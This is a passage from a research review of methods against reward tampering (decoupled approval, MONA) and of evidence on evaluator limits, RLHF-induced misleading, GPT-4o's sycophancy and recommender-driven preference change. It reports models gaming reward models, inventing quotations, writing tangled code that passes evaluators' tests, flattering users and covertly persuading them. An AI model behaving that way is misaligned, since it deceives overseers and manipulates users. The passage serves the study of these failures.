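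Existing remedies that reduced the bias also limited how much the answers improved. Hahm and colleagues collected new preferences and retrained the reward model five times. By the fifth round, the keyword spread much more slowly, but the answers also improved more slowly. Two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features held the keyword to 59% and 67% of answers, and the models trained on them beat the original in 64% and 70% of comparisons. With a third design, the keyword reached 100% of answers and the trained model won over 90% of comparisons. Hahm and colleagues had deliberately trained in the link between bias and quality. It is still unknown whether ordinary training produces such links by itself.

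## Can human evaluators supply the judgments these objectives need?

Decoupled approval and MONA both move the hardest part of a task, judging where each action will lead, from the learner to its evaluator, so the learner doesn't have to plan ahead. In the experiments so far, the evaluator was a program. People can make these judgments for simple tasks, but on harder ones they are slow and make predictable mistakes, which a learner can exploit without tampering with anything.

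### What the objectives ask of people

The evaluator has to forecast the consequences of the agent's actions. The proofs for decoupled approval by Uesato and colleagues assume that she knows the environment well enough to give her highest approval to the action with the best long-term result. She only has to rank the actions, which is easier than estimating the total reward that would follow each one. Some evidence suggests that people judge this way without being told to. In their paper on MONA, Farquhar and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people's feedback on an agent's actions already accounted for future consequences.

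The evaluator also has to judge actions without seeing their results. Under decoupled approval, the agent may never carry out the action she scores, so she may never learn that she was wrong about it. Under MONA, the agent does carry it out, but her approval must not depend on what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a 2025 proposal by Liang and colleagues to show evaluators a simulated outcome before they rate a reply, so that flattery earns less reward. Farquhar and colleagues prefer evaluators' forecasts, because approval that depends on outcomes can bring multi-step hacks back. Evaluators under MONA therefore have to judge without the information that would probably help them most.

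Finally, her mistakes must not depend on what she is judging. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case. If every score is too high by the same constant, the scores still rank the options correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring one is harmless. Random mistakes mostly average out over many judgments. But suppose she gives 2 extra points to any answer that sounds confident. A confident answer worth 2 then beats a hesitant one worth 3, and training will favour answers that sound confident.

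People's mistakes are often of this harmful kind. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) lists earlier findings that people overlook subtle errors and approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. Decoupling can't cancel a preference for assertive answers, for the same reason it can't cancel self-aggrandising actions.

Nobody appears to have published a test of decoupled approval or MONA with human raters, and the same seems to be true of path-specific objectives. The main experiments got the judgments from other sources:

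| Objective | What people would have to supply | What supplied it in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupled approval | A ranking of possible actions, including ones nobody takes | A network trained on the true rewards |
| MONA, programming task | A forecast of how useful a set of tests will be | A language model |
| MONA, camera gridworld | A forecast of how useful a move will be | Values computed from a policy that does the task properly |
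| Path-specific objective | A decision about what is delicate, and a baseline for it | The designers' choices and the simulator's rules |

### The cost of asking a person

Each agent in REALab trained for roughly 100 million steps on an apple-collecting task, with an approval at every step. If a person took five seconds over each approval, training one agent would take about 139,000 hours of their time, or about 69 years of work at 2,000 hours a year.

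Five seconds may be enough to judge a small movement toward an apple, but more interesting judgments take longer. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, paid people to check whether single sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. Working alone, they managed about 25 sentences an hour. Wen and colleagues asked experienced student programmers whether short programs were correct, and they took about nine minutes per program. At those speeds, 100 million judgments would take far longer:

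| Judgment | Time for each | Working years for 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| A small movement (assumed) | 5 seconds | 69 |
| Whether a sentence is accurate | 2.4 minutes | about 2,000 |
| Whether a program is correct | 9.3 minutes | about 7,750 |

Taking a majority vote among several raters improves accuracy but multiplies the labor. In Jain and colleagues' study, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, while a majority vote with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence was right 80.6% of the time. Collecting that many ratings for 100 million sentences would take about 11,000 working years instead of about 2,000.

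These totals are higher than a realistic use of approval would require. When each action is a whole program, one action replaces many small ones, so no one would need 100 million judgments. Learners can also need much less feedback than the REALab agents did. Uesato and colleagues point to approval-based methods from 2018 and 2019 that learned the Atari game Bowling and simple 3D Minecraft levels from less than 15 minutes of human feedback. These methods also learned from unlabelled experience, by training part of the network to reconstruct what the agent saw. So people can train an agent through approval with little feedback when the task is simple and good play is easy to recognise. These results are not evidence about tampering, because they come from ordinary approval without a separate query action.

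### A model that stands in for the evaluator

The usual way to save human effort is to train a reward model on a sample of people's judgments and let it score everything else. Wen and colleagues distinguish three scores that can be confused in this procedure: one that reflects what the designer wants, one that people give, and one that the model predicts they would give. Training against the reward model directly raises only the predicted score, although people's ratings can rise with it. The reward model copies people's errors and adds its own, and both kinds of error depend on the action it is judging.

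The incentive-removing objectives don't protect this model. Decoupled approval stops an action from changing its own score, but if the model overrates some kind of action, the learner still learns from its queries to take such actions. MONA explicitly leaves the learner with an incentive to influence the approval it receives.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) shows how large the resulting gap can be. It trained language models on medical questions and scored their answers against written rubrics, which differ from a model of human ratings but are similarly imperfect. A separate "gold" score measured real quality on a different and harder set of health questions. Both scores rose at first, but the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training score kept rising to 72%. By step 600 the gap between them had grown from 29 to 44 points, which implies a gold score of about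 28%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. The harder questions may explain part of each gap, but they can't explain why the gold score fell during training.

Not every flawed scorer produces this pattern. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a 2025 analysis of selection among several answers, in which quality could rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the scorer's errors favour the answers that optimisation selects. In one example, a prompt change raised a score for the quality of a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model was imitating the expected wording and had become no more precise at identifying defects.

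A designer can collect new human judgments as the learner changes and retrain the model on them. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows the learner's exploitation of the model, but each round helps less than the one before. Each round also requires more of the human judgments that the model was meant to replace.

Correcting a known bias can create new problems. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against a published reward model and subtracted points for long answers. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also began to express more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Neither change occurred in training without the penalty. Each setting had four training runs, so a single unusual run is unlikely to explain the result.

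Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can show whether retraining removed a bias or replaced it with another, because the new bias appears only in the answers the retrained model writes. A designer can distinguish the two cases by measuring several biases at once in those new answers. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out a new bias.

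Learned approvers have hardly been tested with these objectives. The agent in Heath's camera gridworld avoided the hack but barely learned the task, and Heath notes that the learned approval may have been too weak a signal to teach it anything.

### When wrong answers become convincing

Wen and colleagues tested what this kind of training does to real evaluators. They trained two 7-billion-parameter language models further with reinforcement learning and asked people to judge answers from before and after this training. One model answered questions about long stories by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Its reward came from a model of human judgments, which was specific to the task in one version and trained on general preferences from the website Chatbot Arena in another. The other model wrote programs and was rewarded when they passed their two simplest tests, because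 a pilot study had shown that people check programs with a few simple tests.

Thirty-five freelancers with experience in reading and question-answering judged the answers, and ten students judged the programs. They had three minutes per question or ten minutes per program, earned more for correct judgments, and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

| Task and reward | Judgments that were wrong, before → after | Wrong answers accepted as right, before → after |
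|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval of the models' answers rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points, but the answers were hardly any more accurate. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss. They worked at least as hard on the trained model's answers. They used the full three minutes on the questions both times, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

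The trained question-answering model invented more plausible quotations and statistics and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that still passed the evaluators' own tests, which the model had never seen.

For about a year, this was the best evidence that ordinary training on human feedback teaches models to mislead people. But in December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported serious faults in the set-up in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The reward model never saw the stories, so it could score arguments only on how persuasive they sounded. The model being trained saw only the beginning of each story, which was too little to settle the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases, so it could hardly learn to answer correctly and learned to be convincing instead.

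Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern, in which predicted reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full stories and switched to a newer learner, Llama 3.1, with some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the exploitation disappeared. With the newer learner and the shortened stories, accuracy stayed near chance, but the exploitation still disappeared. So the original pattern seems to have depended on the older model as well as on the missing text.

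They corrected only the version with the general reward model and didn't repeat the human study. The programming task had a milder form of the same fault, since about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short. A tight limit on program length may also have encouraged the dense code. The original team replied that limited information is part of realistic human evaluation, though their paper hadn't mentioned the shortened texts.

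The critique greatly weakens the claim that standard training produces misleading models by default, but it doesn't invalidate the finding that people accepted more wrong answers. The fault is also relevant to approval. A reward model judging an answer without the story is in much the same position as a person judging a plan without being able to tell where it leads, and in both cases the learner can gain more by being convincing than by being correct.

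### The GPT-4o update

Chandna and colleagues accept that models in real products have learned to please people at the expense of the truth. The clearest example is an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

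The update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that these ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, and that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data. User feedback was probably an important cause of the flattery, but how important isn't known, because OpenAI didn't publish a test that isolates the effect of the ratings.

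OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the ones it used to decide on a release measured flattery. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the good results with users, and later called that decision wrong.

The trial was a poor safeguard because its measures included the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the training, so a model that had learned to win such ratings would do well. The expert testers were more independent evaluators, and their doubts proved justified.

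Myopic training would not have prevented GPT‑4o's sycophancy, because a flattering reply can earn a thumbs-up immediately. MONA might have, if an expert's approval had replaced the user's rating and the expert had noticed the flattery. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That could reduce flattery that users come to regret. But if training rewards a reply for the satisfaction that users later report, the model also gains by changing what satisfies them, which is the incentive these objectives are meant to remove. Training on someone's forecast of long-term satisfaction instead would avoid this, but it would require a good forecaster.

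### Larger actions, AI assistance and approval in advance

Supporters of approval reply that people could judge a smaller number of high-level actions, such as instructions to another system, rather than millions of tiny movements. They could do this with help from AI, before the actions are carried out. Uesato and colleagues and Farquhar and colleagues suggest different parts of this arrangement, but neither group tested it with people.

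Larger actions reduce the number of judgments, and a goal such as "go to that room" is easier to assess than a motor command. But an action can be too large to assess. Even before the reinforcement learning, the student programmers misjudged 31% of programs, although they had up to ten minutes for each and could run the code. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping steps small enough to judge accurately, which limits how much effort larger actions can save.

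The evidence for AI assistance is better, though modest. Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that was right about 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for the human raters. However, people did better than the AI when it was unsure. Having people judge only the 280 sentences (15%) on which the AI was least confident raised overall accuracy to 89.3% and saved most of the labour.

Jain and colleagues then tried nine ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. The only one that clearly worked was showing them the search results and quotations the AI had found, without its reasoning or verdict. This raised individual accuracy on these sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%, and in a larger follow-up brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did much better than unassisted raters if the AI was right and worse if it was wrong.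 Showing two opposing AI arguments, a simple form of debate, didn't help.

As the pool of raters gained practice, their unassisted accuracy on the whole set rose to 82.7%, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them significantly less accurate. Practice may therefore improve accuracy more than assistance does, at least for this task.

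These experiments differ from MONA's setting in two ways. The raters checked facts they could look up, whereas a MONA overseer has to forecast an action's consequences. Also, no model was training against the raters' judgments. An AI fact-checker that handled 85% of the scoring during training would itself be a learned approver, with the weaknesses described above.

Approval before execution has the least evidence behind it. It ensures that an action can't corrupt its own score, and the agent could skip any action that scores too low. But the evaluator still has to read the agent's proposal, which can mislead her. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an agent could explain why its action is a good idea before she scores it, and they warn that this makes single-step hacks more likely. Wen and colleagues' question-answering model had a similar chance to explain its answers, and it invented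 quotations to support them. An evaluator might do better with verified quotations from an independent source and without the agent's argument, as Jain and colleagues' raters did at first. Nobody seems to have tried this against a model trained to win the evaluator's approval.

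## Do real people's preferences change as the simulations assume?

Real people don't seem to react to opposing posts as reliably as the users in Evans and Kasirzadeh's simulation do. There is better evidence that people move toward what they see, although most of the measured effects are small. Nobody seems to have tested whether people drift toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. Each recommender simulation had one of these rules written into it:

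| Rule | Simulation | What happens to a simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing content polarises | Evans and Kasirzadeh | Each opposing post raises her chance of clicking on her own side's posts by about 5.5% |
| People come to like what they see | Krueger and colleagues, later Farquhar and colleagues | Each article adds 0.003 to her interest in its topic |
| People drift toward preferences that are easier to satisfy | Carroll and colleagues | She tends to adopt preferences that suit the feed she expects |

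Most of the field evidence is about American politics, so it is a better guide to how opinions change than to how people come to like football or a singer.

### Opposing views on Twitter and Facebook

Evans and Kasirzadeh drew their rule partly from a Twitter field experiment in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018). In October 2017, the researchers surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used the site at least three times a week, then offered a random group $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organisations and other prominent voices on the opposing side. Participants didn't know this when they agreed to follow it.

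Republicans who received the offer became more conservative by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. Democrats became more liberal by 0.02 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Republicans who correctly answered every weekly question about the tweets became more conservative by an estimated 0.60 points, but there were only 53 of them.

The simulated effect is stronger and more general. Eight opposing posts raise the strong-left user's chance of clicking on a left-wing post from 0.40 to about 0.61, whereas Bail and colleagues' accounts sent roughly 720 messages. The two effects aren't directly comparable, because one is a change in clicking and the other a change in policy opinions. Simulated users also react the same way whether they lean left or right, and they react even to posts they ignore. Bail and colleagues paid people to pay attention, and they warn that Twitter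 users might otherwise ignore such messages. They couldn't identify why the Republicans moved. The cause may have been the opposing views, seeing more politics of any kind, or a dislike of political elites.

Later experiments mostly haven't found this backlash. In *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side*, Casas, Menchen-Trevino and Wojcieszak (2022) recruited 958 people and had about two thirds of them read six political articles over twelve days. Liberals read sites such as Breitbart, and conservatives read sites such as Mother Jones. Their views on five issues, including immigration and gun control, didn't become more extreme, even among people with strong political identities. Hostility toward people with different views rose slightly on some issues, but these increases were no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of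 comparisons.

Casas and colleagues acknowledge that six articles are a much weaker treatment than a month of tweets, so their study isn't a direct replication. But they also describe a field experiment by Levy in which Facebook users subscribed to up to four news outlets. Opposing news made those users less hostile to the other party but didn't change their policy views.

A larger test took place on Facebook during the 2020 US election. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan et al., 2023) reports an experiment that cut the content users saw from like-minded sources by about a third, which also increased what they saw from the other side. This change would have polarised users in Evans and Kasirzadeh's simulation, but among 23,377 real users it had no detectable effect on any of eight measures, including how extreme their ideology was.

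Opposing content may attract people in some conditions and repel them in others, which would explain these mixed results. *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026) analyses a mathematical model with this feature and concludes that changing an algorithm without knowing which condition holds can backfire in either direction. Sparr's simulated users, who move toward nearby posts and away from distant ones, are more plausible in this respect than users who are always repelled.

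The simulation may also be wrong about how opposing posts affect immediate engagement. Simulated users rarely click on them, so the recommender has to lose clicks now to gain them later. But *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* describes a pattern in which users of X (formerly Twitter), especially Democrats, reply to posts that conflict with their values, and the algorithm then shows them more of these posts. If replies count as engagement, opposing posts can increase engagement immediately, and even a myopic recommender would have a reason to show them. The paper's evidence is consistent with this feedback loop, but nobody has yet tested it causally.

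### Do people come to like what they see?

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of YouTube's interface and controlled its recommendations. In their three main studies, participants watched a first video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more. After each video, a "balanced" recommender offered two videos from each side, and a "slanted" one offered three from the same side as the video just watched and one from the other.

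With the slanted recommender, liberals chose liberal videos more often by 6 percentage points, and conservatives chose conservative ones more often by 12. But people picking at random would have shifted by about 12 points, because the slanted list contained more of these videos. So the change in viewing needn't reflect a change in taste.

Attitudes hardly changed. The slanted recommender had a significant effect on policy views in only two groups, both in the same study, and the effects were 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. A fourth study showed people a fixed sequence of increasingly extreme videos and also found no substantial effect. Videos can still persuade some people, since the first video in the sequence did affect moderates' views. The viewing sessions lasted only about 23 minutes on average, and Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from months of viewing.

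Some longer experiments on real feeds have found changes. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension for ten days to change how many hostile partisan posts people saw on X. One experiment cut these posts by 91%, and another increased them by 23%. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) extended the technique to Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. They tested five ranking algorithms that promoted, for example, constructive posts or news from varied sources.

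In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) instead randomly assigned X users to the platform's algorithm or to a chronological feed. The algorithm showed more conservative content and less from traditional media. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm became more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as crime and immigration, and to find the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

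| Experiment | People | Length | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 8,883 | About 23 minutes | Mostly none, at most 0.05 on a 0–1 scale |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 | 10 days | 2.1 degrees less partisan hostility, out of 100, with fewer hostile posts |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 | About 7 weeks | 4.7 and 5.5 percentage points on the two questions above, after switching the algorithm on |
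| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 | 6 months | 1.5 degrees off the gap in feelings toward the two parties |
| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 | During the 2020 election | None measurable |

In the X experiment, switching the algorithm on changed people's views, but switching it off had little effect. The last three columns don't show this asymmetry. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that people kept following those activists after it was switched off. The change persisted partly in the list of accounts people followed, so it may not have been a lasting change in what they liked.

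According to Stray and colleagues, earlier large experiments on Facebook and Instagram found that limiting reshared posts or bringing back chronological feeds had no effect on polarization. But Nature Asia's summary of the X study points out that such experiments couldn't determine whether previous exposure to the algorithm had already shaped people's views.

Together, the feed experiments modestly support the second rule for political attitudes. They don't support a fixed increase for every article seen. Even on X, party loyalty didn't change. The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift faster than deeper political identities.

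The evidence is thinner for ordinary tastes. Carroll and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Adomavicius and colleagues as an example of recommenders affecting preferences. That study examined anchoring, in which a number people have just seen, such as a predicted rating, pulls their own judgment toward it. Growing fond of a topic through exposure is a different process. Cai and colleagues' matched comparisons of logged recommendations come closer to measuring it, but they estimate the effect of single items and can't show how a taste develops.

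### Preferences that are easier to satisfy

Carroll and colleagues say they can't guarantee that their results would carry over to real users, and no field experiment seems to have tested their rule. The feed experiments can't test it indirectly either, because people whose preferences shift toward what they see will often also end up with preferences that their feed satisfies.

The two rules make different predictions about how expectations affect preferences. If exposure alone changes people, two users with identical feeds should change in the same way. But if people adopt convenient preferences, a user who expects her football-filled feed to last should come to like football more than one who expects it to end next week. An experimenter could test this by showing two groups the same posts and varying only what they are told about their future feeds. Stray and colleagues' experiment doesn't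 include this comparison, because participants didn't know which ranking they had.

Evans and Kasirzadeh's recommender had a reason to polarise users because polarised users were more engaged in their simulation. When Stray and colleagues tested rankings that reduced polarisation among real users, daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. These changes could come from the posts themselves rather than from any change in the users, but they are small and go in both directions, so polarising users may not be a dependable way to increase engagement.

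Slanted recommendations can also drive people away, but Evans and Kasirzadeh's simulated users never leave. In one of Liu and colleagues' studies, slanted recommendations kept moderates who had started with a liberal video watching for 7.3 minutes longer, but in another, moderates who had started with a conservative video watched for 4.9 minutes less.

### Covert persuasion by a chatbot

A chatbot can argue with a person directly, so it might change opinions more than a feed does. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions. In the first, a chatbot covertly argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. In the second, people used an unmodified chatbot. In the third, they used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly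 persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments, which assign people to open persuasion, probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into such a conversation.

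Part of the effect of an open conversation fades. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a British study, found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. If the 21 points faded at the same rate, 8 or 9 would be left, still far more than 1.

The result is reassuring about one kind of covert persuasion, but only indirect evidence about the systems in the simulations. The researchers told the chatbot what to argue for. It didn't learn from engagement or ratings, and it had to wait for the topic to arise. A system whose reward depended on changing someone's mind might learn to raise the topic itself, or to start the kind of open conversation that worked so well. But a system trained on engagement would have no reason to argue about economic policy unless that kept people talking.

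### What a small average can hide

An average shift of 1 point could mean that everyone moved a little, or that 2% of people moved by 50 points and nobody else moved. The second case is more worrying when a system learns from each user's responses. Williams and Carroll's language model learned to single out vulnerable users even when they made up only 2% of the simulated population.

Even a large experiment could miss such a group. Liu and colleagues' main studies could reliably detect average effects as small as about 0.02 to 0.04 on their scale from 0 to 1. If 2% of participants had moved from one end of the scale to the other, the average would have changed by 0.02, about the smallest effect the studies could detect. Finding susceptible people requires either much larger samples or repeated measurements of the same people.

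The field experiments also fixed their treatments in advance and did not adjust what each person saw based on what had already influenced that person. Their results therefore measure the average effect of a particular feed. An optimiser searching over many feeds could probably have a larger effect, but how much larger is unknown.

Small effects can also matter when they reach many people. In a country with 100 million voters, 1 percentage point is a million people. Stray and colleagues compare their reduction in polarization of about 1.5 degrees with a long-run increase of 0.6 degrees a year, so it would undo about two and a half years of that increase. But individual shifts add up like this only if they are in the same direction. X's algorithm, which promoted conservative content, could cause such shifts. A recommender that pushes each user further toward her own side could move many people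 while leaving the national average unchanged.

Smaller effects weaken a recommender's incentive to influence users. If the polarising effect in Evans and Kasirzadeh's simulation were a tenth as large, the recommender would need to show the strong-left user 137 left-wing posts, instead of 14, to gain from having first shown them a right-wing post. A platform that keeps its users for years could easily show that many, so the incentive can remain even when the effect is weak, as long as the effect lasts.

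If the weaker effect also faded, halving every 50 posts, the total gain would never exceed about 0.16 clicks, which is too little to make up for the 0.3 clicks lost by showing the right-wing post. Simulations that leave out fading could therefore show an incentive where a real recommender would have none. Few of the experiments above measured how long their effects lasted.

### Calibrating a simulated user

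To set these numbers from data, a researcher would need to randomly assign people to different recommenders for months and record what each person saw and chose. Carroll and colleagues' method can learn from such records. They expect it to need much more data, and more varied data, for real users than for simulated ones, because real preferences also depend on beliefs about the world.

Clicks alone wouldn't show whether people's preferences had changed. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, people's choices changed largely because the list of videos changed. Carroll and colleagues' choice model allows for this by including each item's share of the list, but a separate survey of what people want would help check the model. A researcher would also need to put everyone back on the same feed afterwards, to see which differences persist, and track the accounts they follow. Ideally, some participants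 would be new to the platform.

Stray and colleagues' experiment comes closest to this. They recorded 196 million items that people saw and 84 million engagement events, under five randomly assigned algorithms and a control. Their browser extension covered only desktop browsers. They also surveyed participants three times, though the last survey had only 3,739 responses. Nobody appears to have used these records to fit a model of changing preferences.

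A fitted simulator should reproduce the results of experiments that weren't used to build it. Evans and Kasirzadeh's simulator would probably fail this test, since it implies that Nyhan and colleagues' change to Facebook should have polarised people. A good simulator would also have to reproduce the asymmetry on X, where switching the algorithm off didn't reverse the effects of switching it on.

Language models posing as users need the same kind of test. No published study seems to have checked whether they change over weeks of recommendations or conversation as real people do. The chatbot experiment can serve as a benchmark, since a realistic simulated population should move by about 1 point under eight weeks of covert argument and by about 21 after one open conversation. If simulated users were persuaded by the covert argument much more easily, manipulation would look more effective than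 it is.

Matching those two averages would still leave the spread unchecked, which matters for a learner that targets the most persuadable users. Training also searches for whatever influences the simulated user, including phrases that would have no effect on a person. Like REALab's tampering detector, a simulated user could pass every test beforehand and still mislead a designer once a recommender starts training on it.
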